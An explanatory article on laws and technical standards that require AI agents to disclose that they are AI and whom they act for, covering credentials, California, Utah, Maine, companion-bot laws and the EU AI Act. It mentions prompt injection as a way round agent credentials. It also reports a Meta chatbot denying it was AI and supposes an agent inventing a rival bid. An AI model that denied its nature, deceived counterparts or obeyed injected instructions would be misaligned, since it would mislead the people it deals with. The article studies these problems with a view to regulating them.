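# Disclosure and identification rules for AI agents acting among humans online

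## What an AI agent can be asked to reveal about itself

Disclosure and identification rules require AI agents, software that acts online on someone's behalf, to tell those they deal with certain facts about themselves. Some of these rules are laws, and others are platforms' terms of use or technical standards that companies adopt voluntarily. They are a response to AI systems that now phone businesses, write messages, browse shops and make payments, often in places that people built for one another. Many people cannot tell these systems' voices or writing from a human's.

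An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions such as sending messages, browsing or buying, with limited human direction at each step. Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, distinguish agents from other software in two ways. An agent interacts directly with the world, for instance with a flight-booking site, while a chatbot interacts only with its user. An agent can also adapt to a loosely worded task instead of followingfixed steps like a conventional program. The boundary is a matter of degree, so any count of agents needs a cutoff. To be included in the survey of 30 products in *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a system had to reliably make at least three tool calls (commands to other software) without step-by-step instructions, and be able to change something outside the conversation.

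An agent's principal is the person or organisation it acts for. Its counterpart is the person, website or other agent it deals with.

### One dinner, several counterparts

Suppose a diner asks her agent to book a table for four on Saturday, warn the restaurant about a nut allergy and pay the deposit. The agent phones the restaurant and reaches a human host, who can judge the caller only by its voice. It then emails the kitchen about the allergy, and a manager reads the message some hours later. It pays the deposit on a booking site, where its counterpart is software that receives page requests and a card number.

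The call may also reach another agent. *How AI can turn restaurant phone lines into profit centers* (McCarthy, 2026) recommends AI phone agents to restaurants as a way to stop losing money. If the restaurant uses one, the two agents agree on the dinner time and no human hears the conversation.

### Five questions

A restaurant in this position could want to know five things, and it could get a true answer about one and still not know the other four.

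| Question | What the restaurant learns from a true answer | What it still does not know |
|---|---|---|
| Is this AI? | A machine is making the call | Whose machine it is, and whether anyone will turn up |
| Which agent is it? | The same agent booked last week and nobody came | Who is responsible for it |
| For whom does it act? | The principal is a diner, or a firm that resells tables | Whether that principal agreed to this booking |
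| What may it do? | It may book for four and spend up to £40 on a deposit | Whether it will keep to those limits |
| Is there a distinct person behind the account? | One real person holds the account and has no second one on the site | Who that person is, and whether the person or an agent is using the account |

*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), a proposal for legal infrastructure, says that an organisation that accepts a customer's unregistered agent does not know who the customer is, whether the customer authorised the agent, how far that authority extends, or whether today's agent is the one the customer configured. Ordinary customer checks do not help much, because they identify the human and reveal nothing about the agent.

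The question "Which agent is it?" is hard to answer because "agent" can refer to different things. In *AI Identity*, Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026) distinguish between the trained model, the configured agent (a model with its instructions, tools and credentials) and the running process on a particular machine. One configuration can run as thousands of processes at once. Chan and colleagues prefer to use the agent instance, which is the model as it runs for one user, with its own history, tools and memory. Two instances of the same model can have different users and behave differently, so they may deserve different treatment.

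Even instances can be awkward to count. In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) imagine a user whose agent makes seventeen copies of itself to speed up a home internet connection. The copies enlist other companies' models, and the home network ends up using a defence contractor's network. It is unclear whether the original and its copies are one agent or eighteen. An agent identifier is a label that lets others link and trace the actions of one agent, or of one running copy of it, so its designer must first decide what the label attaches to.

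The same three authors distinguish "thin" identification, which ties an act to a human principal, from "thick" identification, which sorts agents into lasting units with coherent goals of their own. They argue that the law will need both, because agents will do things that their principals neither foresaw nor controlled. That forecast is contestable, but the distinction is useful without it. For example, a restaurant that can bill a diner for a missed booking has little reason to care which copy of her agent called.

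Knowing who the principal is does not settle what the agent may do. South (2025), in *Identity Management for Agentic AI*, uses the computer security distinction between authentication, which establishes who is asking, and authorisation, which determines whether this agent may take this action for this principal at this time. Many agents blur the two by working through the user's login, so the service records the agent's actions as the user's. South calls this impersonation and recommends delegation instead, where the principal grants the agent limited authority in a form that names both the user and the agent.

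### Four deceptions

*AI Booking Bots Are Flooding UK Restaurants* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Dave Strauss, co-owner of the restaurant Bouchon Racine, answered a call in November 2026 from what sounded like a very realistic human. Something seemed slightly off, so Strauss asked whether the caller was a bot and learned that it was "an AI booking process". The caller did not lie, but a busier host might never have asked and would have hung up believing they had spoken to a human. A rule requiring agents to say they are AI at the start of a call, without being asked, is meant to prevent this mistake.

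The same answer does little to prevent deception about how many people are speaking. *Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024) describes a buyer on an auction site who makes low offers through several invented personas, so that the seller comes to undervalue the item. Even if each persona carried an AI label, the seller would still count them as separate bidders. It would help the seller to know whether the accounts share a principal or each belong to a different real person. The paper also describes networks of AI-run accounts that only repost what real people have written, which creates a false crowd even though none of the posts are AI-generated.

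A third deception is about whose interests the agent serves. Adler and colleagues use the term "misleading agents" for agents that hide this, including those that openly present themselves as AI but claim to act for a user who does not exist. In the restaurant case, an agent that asks for an anniversary table could be working for a reseller who plans to auction it. A concierge who books tables for celebrities raises a similar concern in InternetUA's *У Британії ШІ-боти телефонують у ресторани та бронюють столики* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of a Guardian story. She complains that when a booking is made through an app, the restaurant has no idea who is coming, and the guest may not come at all. She has a commercial interest in saying this because she sells personal connections, but an empty table costs the restaurant the same whether or not anyone meant to deceive it.

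The fourth is about authority. An agent might agree to a £100 cancellation fee, and the diner might later say that she never allowed it to. *Law at the Speed of AI* treats this as the reverse of *Moffatt v Air Canada*, a 2024 Canadian case in which the airline's AI had misstated its terms. The dispute can arise without anyone lying, because an agent can misread its instructions. According to GeekRadar's *Gemini can take a later table* (2026), Google's calling agent works from a brief that the user approves before the call. It ends the call if a request falls outside the brief, and it cannot give a card number. Those limits protect the diner, but the host hears only the conversation and cannot independently check what the brief permits.

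The answer to "Which agent is it?" is useful afterwards, when a restaurant wants to link tonight's no-show to last week's and refuse that agent's next call. This scheme does not pair the question with a specific deception.

### Notices for people, markings for software

Rule writers must also choose what form the answer takes. Disclosure means telling people, in a way they can notice, that they are dealing with AI, such as through a sentence at the start of a call, a line at the top of an email, or a label beside an account name. A machine-readable marking is a signal that software can detect but people may not see, such as metadata attached to a file or a watermark hidden in an image.

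An agent that deals with both a host on the telephone and a booking site's software needs a spoken label for the host and a machine-readable marking for the software, because the host cannot read metadata and the software will not act on a spoken sentence. People overlook labels, and markings get lost or removed. Chan and colleagues note that people can strip metadata from content and can potentially remove watermarks. Many markings also describe the content rather than the sender. A watermark in the allergy email would show that a model produced the words, but the diner might have drafted the email with a chatbot and sent it herself.

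Websites have long relied on a cruder signal, the user-agent string. This is a line of text that a browser or other program sends with each request to identify itself, and a programmer can set it to anything. Staufer and colleagues recorded what the 30 agents in their index did at the end of 2025. Seven had published stable user-agent strings and network addresses that a website could use to check them. Six used strings like those of the Chrome browser, which made their visits resemble a person's. For 21 of the 30, the team found no documented practice of disclosing by default that the agent was AI. The team relied on public documents and correspondence with developers and did not test the agents, so some of the 21 may have had an undocumented practice of disclosing it.

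### Signatures, credentials and revocation

A digital signature is much harder to fake than a line of text. The signer's software generates two mathematically linked numbers, called keys. The signer keeps the private key secret and publishes the public key. To sign a message, the software condenses it into a short fingerprint and combines that fingerprint with the private key. Anyone with the public key can then run a matching calculation, which succeeds only if the private key produced this signature for this exact message. If someone changes even one word after signing, the check fails.

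A thief could still record a signed message and send it again. Otsuka and colleagues describe schemes in which the agent signs each request together with the time, the web address and a one-off number, so a recorded copy is useless later. Signed web requests, which let an agent identify itself to a website at each visit, build on the same idea.

A signature shows that the holder of a certain key sent the message, but not who the holder is. A credential supplies that information. It is a digitally signed statement about an agent or person that others can check. An issuer, such as a bank or the company behind the agent, verifies some facts and signs a statement that includes the agent's public key. The agent presents the statement to the relying party, which is the website, shop or service that checks it before acting. The relying party verifies the issuer's signature and the expiry date, then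 sends a fresh random number for the agent to sign, as evidence that the agent holds the private key and has not just copied somebody else's credential.

The statement can contain a lot or very little. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes a token that names the human principal, the task, the permitted tools and destinations, a budget and an expiry. For the dinner, it might cap the deposit at £40 and expire on Saturday night. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) would add the operator, the running instance and the evidence needed to reconstruct what the agent did. A personhood credential reveals far less, proving that its holder is a real and distinct person without revealing which one. As a middle course, Chan and colleagues suggest that a trusted intermediary hold the principal's name and release it only when needed, much as internet providers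 share user information in a criminal investigation. The restaurant could then get redress without collecting the name of every diner whose agent calls.

Revocation means withdrawing a credential before it expires, for example because someone has stolen the key or the diner has changed her mind. The issuer can publish a list of withdrawn credentials for relying parties to check, or notify them directly. It can also issue credentials that last only minutes and decline to renew them. South regards revocation as largely unsolved where an agent has passed part of its authority to other agents, using credentials that work without contacting the issuer. The diner's cancellation may then not reach every agent in the chain. Limiting the number of times a credential can be used at least caps the damage before the cancellation arrives.

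All of this depends on the issuer checking what it certifies. Chan and colleagues give the example of TRUSTe, which certified websites' privacy policies, often without any checks. They cite a 2009 study by Edelman, which found that sites with a TRUSTe certificate were significantly less trustworthy than sites without one. All of this also depends on the cryptography being secure. Adler and colleagues assumed in 2024 that AI systems could not get past state-of-the-art cryptography, and anyone who relies on signatures has to keep reviewing that assumption and be ready to change signature schemes.

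A valid credential also does not guarantee good conduct. Otsuka and colleagues give the example of prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the agent reads. The agent then follows those instructions while its credential still passes every check. The researchers also note that an operator can run hundreds of copies under one credential, so a valid credential does not show that its holder is unique.

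### Who has to answer

An agent is not a legal entity, so a rule has to place the duty on someone else. The provider develops an AI system, or has another firm develop it, and offers it under its own name. The deployer uses the system under its own authority, as a concierge firm does when it runs booking agents for clients. The platform operates the site or service where the agent appears. The user is the individual who sets the task, such as a diner who asks an agent to book a table. She would not be a deployer under the European Union's AI Act, which excludes purely personal use from its definition of the term.

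A provider can build an announcement into every call its product makes, so that deployers do not omit it through carelessness. The provider has less control over people who run their own copies. Chan and colleagues warn that checks on companies could be ineffective if many users modify and deploy their own agents, and Adler and colleagues note that users of some open models can simply delete the watermarking function from the code.

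Deployers know the setting, including who is on the line and what the agent is there to do. Staufer and colleagues found that platforms for building business agents generally leave disclosure to the customer. They describe the finished agent as a joint product that neither company fully controls or can see into. A duty on one company may therefore depend on facts that only the other has. Users also have only part of the information. The diner knows whom the agent acts for but may not know how it introduced itself.

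The choice matters most when the deployer is dishonest. Someone who books tables under invented names to resell them gains when the AI caller doesn't identify itself, and a duty to disclose threatens them only if somebody can trace the calls. Honest firms will comply, but that could make matters worse for the host, who gets used to hearing AI callers announce themselves and may start to assume that any caller who doesn't is a person.

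A platform can reverse the burden of proof by admitting only agents that present a valid credential, or by giving those agents better access, so that it no longer relies on dishonest actors to identify themselves. Adler and colleagues draw on an economic argument that if trustworthy principals can easily prove themselves, they will, and failing to do so becomes a reason for suspicion. The argument holds only if proof is easy and common. Judging by the index, it was not common at the end of 2025, when most of the leading products had no documented practice of disclosing anything by default.

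Strict checks also burden honest agents. Otsuka and colleagues argue that these checks filter by resources more than by trustworthiness, because hobbyists and small organisations lack the staff to manage credentials. Their agents keep working through channels that nobody logs. Faisal reports that the booking platform Resy banned all bots after agents swarmed its restaurants. The ban excludes diners' assistants as well as resellers'. It also can't be enforced on an ordinary telephone line, where a host like Strauss can only ask whether the caller is a bot and decide whether to believe the answer.

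## California's bot law and the US state laws that followed

California was the first US state to outlaw some uses of undisclosed bots. Governor Jerry Brown signed the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1001* (2018), or SB 1001, in September 2018, and it took effect on 1 July 2019. It applies to anyone who uses a bot, but only if they both hide that it is a bot and lie about something else. Most later state laws require disclosure even when there is no other lie, but they place that duty mainly on businesses.

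### What SB 1001 prohibits

Under SB 1001, a bot is an automated online account with "all or substantially all" of its activity "not the result of a person". The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital civil liberties group that lobbied on the bill, wrote after the signing that this wording excludes people who use vacation auto-replies or schedule their tweets. The law does not explain how much automation counts as "substantially all". *A Lack of Closure on Bot Disclosure* (2019), Richard Schwartz's article for the trial lawyers' association ABTL, gives the example of a customer-service account where an employee takes over after a few automated questions. This account might not be a bot, even though software handles much of the conversation. Telephone calls also seem to fall outside the law, because "online" means appearing on a public-facing website or app, but federal telephone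 rules cover some of them.

Someone breaks California's bot law only if they use a bot to communicate with a person in California and intend to mislead that person about its artificial identity. They must also do this to knowingly deceive the person about the content of the message, with the aim of encouraging a purchase or sale or influencing a vote in an election. Schwartz gives the example of an automated account that relays alerts about the California Highway Patrol. Its operator could pass it off as human without breaking the law, because the alerts do not sell anything or influence a vote.

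An operator who discloses that the account is a bot is not liable under SB 1001. The disclosure must be clear, conspicuous and reasonably designed to inform the people the bot deals with. Schwartz thought the word "bot" in the account's name or profile would probably be enough. SB 1001 leaves duties under other laws in place, so an operator who discloses the bot can still be liable under those laws for a lie.

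SB 1001's ban has no size limit, so it also applies to bots on small forums. EFF and ABTL both describe the law as covering only large platforms, those with at least 10 million monthly US visitors. That figure is part of the law's definition of "online platform", but the enacted text uses the term elsewhere only in a clause relieving platforms' service providers, such as web hosts, of any duty.

### A spam account and a shopping agent

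Suppose software writes and sends every post from an account with a woman's name and photograph. The account recommends a diet pill every hour and claims that the pill cured her diabetes. This account is a bot, and Akin Gump's *California's New Bot Law Prohibits Use of Undeclared Bots* (2019) gives a spam Twitter account as an example of one. Its operator breaks the law by pretending that a human is speaking and lying about the pill to sell it.

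The operator has two easy ways to avoid liability under SB 1001. One is to write "automated account" prominently in the profile, which works even if the false claim of a cure stays up. The other is to delete that claim and post only the pill's real price. Readers would still believe that a woman was recommending the pill, but the operator could argue that the content was true.

Suppose a shopper tells her agent to find a used bicycle for up to $300. The agent messages a seller through her marketplace account, haggles and pays. The account may not be a bot under SB 1001, because she has used it herself for years and most of its actions are hers. Even if she opened it for the agent, she chose the goal and the price limit, and SB 1001 does not settle whether actions that an agent takes on someone's instructions are "the result of a person".

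The intent requirements also protect her. She may never have thought about whether the seller would take the agent for a human, and an honest offer deceives nobody about its content. The case is harder if the agent invents a rival offer of $250 to push the price down. If she did not know about the lie, she did not knowingly deceive anyone, so a prosecutor would have to argue that the agent's developer was using the bot and prove the developer's intent.

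SB 1001 therefore costs honest shopping agents almost nothing. It also gives the seller no general right to know that an agent is writing.

### Why lawmakers narrowed the bill

State Senator Bob Hertzberg's original bill was much broader and covered all bots, whatever their purpose. Earlier drafts also required platforms to decide within 72 hours whether to label or remove accounts that users reported as suspected bots. According to CapRadio's *Bot Bill Moves Ahead in California Legislature But Not Without Opposition* (2018), supporters pointed to bots that spread disinformation during the 2016 presidential election and after school shootings. According to a Senate analysis that Schwartz quotes, Russian agents posted more than 131,000 Twitter messages before the election. The analysis also described bots that inflate follower counts and write reviews.

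EFF opposed the broad version on free-speech grounds in a letter of May 2018, *SB 1001 (B.O.T. Act of 2018)*. The First Amendment to the US Constitution protects people from laws that restrict their speech and from many that force them to speak. EFF argued that bots often carry the speech of the people who program them, and that a compulsory label changes what those people are saying. For instance, if an artist built an account whose whole point was that nobody could tell whether a human ran it, a label would destroy the work.

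EFF also predicted in the letter that the bill would fail intermediate scrutiny. Under this test, a court asks whether a law serves a significant government interest, is narrowly tailored to it, and leaves people other good ways to communicate. EFF accepted that preventing the manipulation of consumers and voters might be a significant interest, but not that it could justify labelling poetry bots.

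Its practical objections concerned the 72-hour rule. Platforms use signals such as mouse movements and typing speed to guess whether an account is automated, so they could mistake people who dictate their posts for bots. A speaker's opponents could also file false reports. A person contesting a bot label might then have to prove their identity and lose their anonymity.

By June 2018 Hertzberg said he had narrowed the bill. The final version dropped the platform duty and limited the ban to deception over sales and votes, and EFF called the result a crucial victory. The changes answered EFF's objections but left the law covering little that was not already unlawful. Schwartz observed that almost any commercial violation would also be fraud or negligent misrepresentation if the victim had justifiably relied on the lie. He wondered whether SB 1001 would have any effect beyond "a cumulative obligation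 not to defraud". The law also does not cover propaganda that people post by hand.

SB 1001 is also weak on enforcement, since it does not specify a penalty or say who may sue. Schwartz thought courts would probably not let private individuals sue, because nothing in the bill's history suggests that lawmakers intended it. An Assembly committee expected the state's Department of Justice to spend tens of thousands of dollars on investigating and prosecuting violations, which Schwartz took to mean less than one full-time lawyer a year. Perkins Coie's *I Am Robot* (2019) points to California's Unfair Competition Law, under which the attorney general can seek up to $2,500 per violation. In 2025, legislative staff wrote two long analyses of a bill to strengthen SB 1001, and neither cites a case brought under the law in its six years in force. Any such cases would have been an obvious thing to discuss,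 so there may have been none.

### AB 410 and the second free-speech debate

The 2025 bill was the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 410* (2025), or AB 410, by Assembly Member Wilson. It would have required anyone who used a bot to communicate autonomously to make sure the bot disclosed that it was a bot at first contact, answered truthfully when asked, and did not try to mislead people about what it was. The bill covered only bots that a reasonable person could take for a human, and its new definition of "bot" expressly included the outputs of generative AI. Public prosecutors could have sought $1,000 per violation.

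The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 410* (2025) illustrates the need for a duty to answer truthfully by quoting the magazine WIRED's recent tests of Meta's celebrity-style chatbots. Meta displayed "AI by Meta" under each character's picture, but when WIRED asked a chef character called Max whether it was an AI, it replied, "No AI here, just good ol' fashioned culinary love." Under SB 1001, an operator could argue that the label removed its liability. AB 410 would have made the denial a violation even with the label.

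EFF again objected that a general disclosure rule would violate the First Amendment. Staff of the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection replied in *AB 410* (2025) that generative AI had changed the argument. When a programmer writes a chatbot's answers in advance, they reasoned, the answers are the programmer's speech. But a large language model learns patterns from data, and its makers often cannot predict what it will write. The staff cited Justice Amy Coney Barrett's suggestion in *Moody v. NetChoice*, a 2024 Supreme Court case about social media moderation, that technology may weaken the connection between an AI's output and a human's right to free speech.

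This reply is weaker for agents that closely follow a user's instructions. If a tenant dictates a complaint and her agent sends it to the landlord, the complaint is plainly her speech. The staff conceded that some bots could match a person's message so closely that the bill would affect that person's rights. Their better argument for such cases was that courts usually review disclosure rules less strictly than limits on content and routinely uphold them. Disclosure would still let the tenant say everything she wanted to, but the staff did not fully answer the example of the artist whose work depends on uncertainty and who could not say everything under the rule.

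Oakland Privacy, a local advocacy group, worried about whistleblowers who might one day use bots to speak anonymously. However, a "bot" label does not reveal who runs the account, as EFF acknowledged in 2018. EFF feared then that platforms would demand identification from people who disputed a label. AB 410 did not revive the 72-hour system that would have led to those disputes.

The Assembly passed the bill 77–2, and Microsoft backed it (CalMatters, *AB 410*, 2025). It then went to the Senate Appropriations Committee, whose staff warned of unknown and potentially significant court costs. The committee held the bill on 29 August 2025, and the two-year session ended without another vote on it.

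### Laws that depend on what the customer believes

Utah and Maine had meanwhile regulated undisclosed AI in commerce, whether or not the operator meant to deceive. Under Utah's 2025 amendments, a supplier in a consumer transaction must disclose its use of generative AI if the customer makes a "clear and unambiguous request" (Future of Privacy Forum, *Overview of Utah's 2025 Enacted AI Legislation*, 2025). This helps customers who are already suspicious, like the London restaurateur who asked his caller whether it was a bot, but not those who never think to ask.

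Utah is stricter with people in licensed occupations, who must disclose their use of AI without being asked, but only in interactions that the law classes as high-risk. The Utah Legislature (2025) requires them to do so aloud at the start of a spoken interaction and in writing before a written one. Davis Polk's *Utah scales back reach of generative AI consumer protection law* explains that the original law required disclosure at the start of every consumer interaction in these occupations. Under the Utah Code (2026), the state cannot take enforcement action against a business over disclosure if its AI clearly identifies itself at the start of the interaction and throughout it.

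The Maine Legislature's *Maine Revised Statutes* (2025) forbids anyone to use a chatbot, or any other computer technology, in trade with a consumer in a way that may mislead a reasonable consumer into believing they are dealing with a human. The rule applies whether or not the consumer asks, but a clear and conspicuous notice makes the use lawful. A violation also violates the state's Unfair Trade Practices Act. It is much easier to prove than a breach of SB 1001, because a prosecutor can point to the conversation and does not need evidence of the operator's intent.

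### Companion chatbots

A second group of laws deals with chatbots that people talk to for companionship. California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, covers AI systems that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over many conversations. The operator must tell users that the chatbot is artificial if a reasonable person would otherwise take it for a human. Users can sue if a violation injures them.

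Twelve states had passed companion bot laws by September 2026, according to *What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026). The laws in New York, California and Hawaii were already in effect, and the other nine take effect in 2027. All twelve require disclosure, some at the start of a conversation and others through repeated or constant notices in long ones. Washington goes furthest by requiring providers to prevent their chatbots from claiming to be human to any user, a rule that several other states apply only to minors. All twelve laws also require a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts, a very different purpose from that of SB 1001, which is concerned with sales and votes.

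New York's existing law carries penalties of up to $15,000 a day, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York and California Enact Landmark AI Companion Laws*. In June 2026 the state's lawmakers passed a stricter bill, S9051B, and sent it to Governor Kathy Hochul, Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbots For Minors To Face New Restrictions in NY Bill* (2026) reported. For users under 18, the bill would ban features including outputs that suggest the AI is human, flatter the user, or present the AI's "personal opinions", according to the law firm Fox Rothschild. MultiState's *New York Passes Sweeping AI Legislation Targeting Chatbots and Pricing* says operators would have to check users' ages before offering these features. The bill rests on the assumption that telling a child "this is AI" does not adequately protect them from a chatbot that behaves like a friend. California has also added to its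 rules for children with SB 1119, which builds on SB 243 and was signed in 2026, according to Frankfurt Kurnit's *California Legislation End of Session Check-In*.

### AB 1609 and the right to reach a person

California regulated commercial bots again in AB 1609, which it enacted in September 2026 and which takes effect in January 2027. The text in CalMatters' *AB 1609* (2026) bars businesses with more than $500 million in annual revenue from representing a customer service chatbot as human. If a reasonable person is likely to be misled, the business must also disclose that the chatbot is artificial, in the medium the chatbot uses. A website notice would therefore not cover a telephone chatbot.

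Companies must also give customers a simple way to ask for a human during business hours. The company then has to make a good-faith effort to connect them within 15 minutes, or to offer an appointment within one business day. An early draft required a connection within five minutes, with no alternative. Under the final law, a company meets the good-faith standard if it uses commercially reasonable methods designed to comply, so a 20-minute wait is not necessarily a violation.

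The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1609* (2026) cites a company's survey of 594 consumers, in which 81% said they would rather wait a minute or more for a person than deal with an AI assistant right away. InternetWorks, which opposed the bill, objected that it treated free apps, paid subscriptions and online marketplaces alike. The enacted definition of services excludes those with a free option.

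The table compares the main designs. It includes AB 410, which never became law, and S9051B as lawmakers sent it to the governor. The penalty for S9051B comes from a print published by the New York State Senate that may predate the bill's final version.

| Law | Trigger | Who has the duty | Form | Main exemptions | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1001 | Hidden bot used to deceive over a sale or vote | Anyone using the bot | Clear, conspicuous disclosure, which removes liability | Platforms' service providers | None specified; Unfair Competition Law may apply |
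| Utah | Customer's clear request, or high-risk use in a licensed occupation | Supplier or licensed professional | Answer on request; notice at the start if high-risk | AI that identifies itself at the outset and throughout | State enforcement |
| Maine | Trade that may mislead a reasonable consumer | Anyone trading with a consumer | Clear, conspicuous notice | Uses that would not mislead a reasonable consumer | Unfair Trade Practices Act |
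| California SB 243 | Companion chatbot that could pass for human | Operator | Clear, conspicuous notice | Business chatbots and some narrow functions | Lawsuits by injured users |
| Companion laws in 11 other states | Ongoing conversation with a chatbot | Provider | Notice at the start, or repeated | Business chatbots, except in Hawaii | In New York, up to $15,000 a day |
| New York S9051B (bill) | Banned features offered to under-18s | Operator | Ban on the features | Adult users | Up to $25,000 per violation |
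| California AB 1609 | Customer service chatbot | Business with revenue over $500 million | Notice in the chatbot's own medium; route to a human | Hospitals' care-related communications, credit reporting agencies, business-to-business lines | $5,000, then $10,000 per violation; public prosecutors only |
| California AB 410 (not enacted) | Autonomous bot that could pass for human | Anyone using the bot | Disclosure at first contact; truthful answers | Users already under a more prescriptive disclosure law | $1,000 per violation |

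### Federal attempts to override the states

In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years, but the Senate removed the provision by 99 votes to 1. In December 2025 President Donald Trump signed an executive order that directed the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The order also called for proposals for a federal law that would override these state laws, except those on child safety.

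An executive order cannot repeal a state law, and states kept legislating. Connecticut, Hawaii, Idaho and Oregon were among those that passed companion laws in 2026, and California enacted AB 1609. A federal law with the child-safety exception might leave New York's restrictions for minors in place while overriding Maine's or Utah's rules on ordinary commerce.

### Agents that act for consumers

Few of these laws would apply to the shopper's bicycle agent. Utah's duty to disclose on request falls on the supplier, not the buyer. Maine's law covers trade with a consumer, so it could apply to someone whose agent sells to the public, but a bicycle dealer contacted by a buyer's agent is not a consumer. The companion laws concern what a chatbot tells its own user. They might require the agent to remind the shopper that it is AI, but they would not require it to tell the seller.

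SB 1001 covers consumers' agents only when somebody uses one to deceive. AB 410 would have applied much more broadly, to any "person who uses a bot" for autonomous communication. A shopper's agent would have had to tell the seller in its first message that it was AI. For an honest shopper, this would have meant one extra sentence, plus any loss she suffered if the seller preferred to deal with people. She could also have faced a $1,000 penalty if her agent failed to disclose, even though the company that built it was better placed to make sure it did.

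AB 1609 could make this imbalance more visible. It defines a customer as a natural person but does not rule out requests for human service made by a customer's AI agent. From January 2027, a large retailer may therefore have to try to connect such an agent to an employee within 15 minutes. The retailer's chatbot must not pose as a human, but AB 1609 places no such duty on the customer's agent.

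## The European Union's duty on agents to say they are AI and whom they act for

Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act, which has applied since 2 August 2026, requires providers to build AI systems so that people know when they are dealing with one. The duty applies even without an intent to deceive anyone about a sale or a vote, which California's SB 1001 requires. It also covers agents that act for consumers, which most of the US state laws leave out.

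Article 50 does not mention agents. Most of what it requires of them comes from the *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems*, which the European Commission, the EU's executive body, issued on 20 July 2026. The guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can give an authoritative reading of the Act. They also go further than the Act's wording because, under them, an agent should disclose whom it acts for as well as the fact that it is AI.

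The European Commission's *Article 50* gives the consolidated text of the article, three parts of which matter most for agents. Article 50(1) requires providers to design systems "intended to interact directly with natural persons" so that those people learn they are interacting with AI. Article 50(2) requires providers of systems that generate audio, images, video or text to mark their outputs in a machine-readable form. Article 50(4) requires deployers to label deepfakes, as well as AI-generated text that they publish to inform the public on matters of public interest.

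### The four conditions of Article 50(1)

The duty to tell people they are dealing with AI applies only if four conditions hold. First, the software must be an AI system, which excludes a traditional out-of-office reply. Second, the provider must intend it to interact, meaning that a person can give it input and get a response that depends on that input. One message and one reply are enough, even if the AI writes first. A spam filter does not interact in this sense.

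The interaction must also be direct, meaning that the AI itself communicates with the person, for example by writing and sending an email. The duty does not apply when a customer service employee uses AI to help draft replies, because the customer is dealing with the employee. Finally, the AI must be interacting with a human. An employee who answers for a company qualifies, but the European Commission excludes background calls between AI systems whose outputs are not meant to reach anyone.

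### When the AI is obvious

A provider can skip the notice if the use of AI is obvious to a person who is "reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect". To rely on this exception, the provider has to work out who is likely to encounter the system and judge what an average member of that audience would notice. If the audience is likely to include children or elderly people, the provider must assume less awareness.

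The European Commission wants to limit the exception to cases where there is "almost no doubt left". It accepts that coding assistants available only to professional developers qualify. It rejects the argument that everybody now knows chatbots and agents exist, because people who know this may still fail to recognise one. The draft guidelines that the European Commission (2026) published for consultation in May also exempted AI characters in video games, but the final version exempts them only in single-player games where no other human could be taking part.

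Lawyers disagree about whether ordinary chatbots qualify for the exception for obvious AI. Reed Smith's *Always read the label* advises companies to assume that general-purpose chatbots do not. Lawyers at the firm Stibbe, writing in Lexgo's *AI & Transparency series*, think a clearly labelled chatbot interface makes it obvious that the user is dealing with AI. The disagreement has little practical effect, since a clear label would usually satisfy the duty anyway. An agent that emails or telephones a stranger has a much weaker claim to the exception, because a fluent email contains no clue that a machine wrote it.

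The Stibbe lawyers note that Article 50(1) has no exception for art or satire, although Article 50(4) has a lighter rule for artistic deepfakes. The artist in EFF's objection to California's bill would therefore get no special treatment in the EU.

### What counts as adequate notice

The provider can choose the form of the disclosure, but people must receive it by their first interaction with the agent and be able to notice and understand it. The European Commission suggests an AI label at the top of an agent's email and a spoken statement at the start of a call. An agent can also present a credential, for example from an EU digital identity wallet. Each new person must receive the disclosure, so if a receptionist transfers an agent's call, the agent must identify itself again.

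Several common practices are not enough on their own:

- a statement in the terms and conditions
- metadata or a watermark
- the word "assistant", which could describe a human
- a general notice such as "Services on this website use AI"
- a technical statement such as "this system uses LLMs"
- a distinctive tone during a telephone call

One prominent notice before the first interaction will usually be enough. The Commission expects reminders in riskier settings, such as financial advice, complaints handling and conversations with AI companions. It warns against using them too often, since people learn to ignore notices they see constantly.

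Providers must also design their systems to say that they are AI whenever someone asks. The May draft only encouraged this. The final wording would cover denials like that of Meta's chef character. Even if nobody asks, the system must say that it is AI if the conversation suggests that the person is likely to be confused about this.

### Paragraph 31 and the duty to name the principal

Paragraph 31 of the guidelines covers any agent that can interact with people while carrying out a task, such as making a booking, managing correspondence, negotiating a contract or buying something. Providers must design these agents to disclose "both their artificial nature and the person on whose behalf they are acting". The European Commission's reason for the second disclosure is that it should be clear who delegated authority to the agent and who is accountable for the consequences.

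A provider often cannot know in advance whom an agent will meet. An agent built to compare prices on websites might end up chatting with a human seller. In such cases, the provider must design and instruct the agent to disclose itself wherever it is "reasonably likely" to interact with a person. The Commission wants this done "at the architecture level", so a line in the agent's instructions alone would not be enough.

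The wording leaves some doubt about whether an agent must name its principal in unpredictable encounters. The sentence on these encounters requires the agent to disclose "itself as such", which DLA Piper (2026) paraphrases as disclosing itself as AI. A provider could argue that this does not include naming the principal. However, the general duty comes earlier in the paragraph and has no such limit, so the safer reading is that both disclosures apply.

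Paragraph 31 also protects the agent's own user. The agent should identify itself to her at every new interaction and at key steps, such as when it asks for her authorisation or reports back. This also applies when it relies on another AI system's output. If a letting company's AI agent promises the user's agent a repair on Tuesday, the user's agent should again make clear that it is AI when it reports the promise to her.

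The final guidelines are considerably stricter on agents than the draft was:

| Issue | Draft, May 2026 | Final guidelines, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Which agents are covered | Those designed to interact with their users and potentially with others | Those capable of interacting with their users or with others |
| Naming the principal | Not mentioned | Required |
| Provider cannot predict contact with people | Instruct the agent to disclose itself where contact is likely | Build in disclosure, and instruct the agent to disclose itself, where contact is reasonably likely |
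| Agents working through other agents | Not mentioned | Covered if the other agents deal directly with people |
| Someone asks whether it is AI | Disclosure encouraged | Disclosure required |
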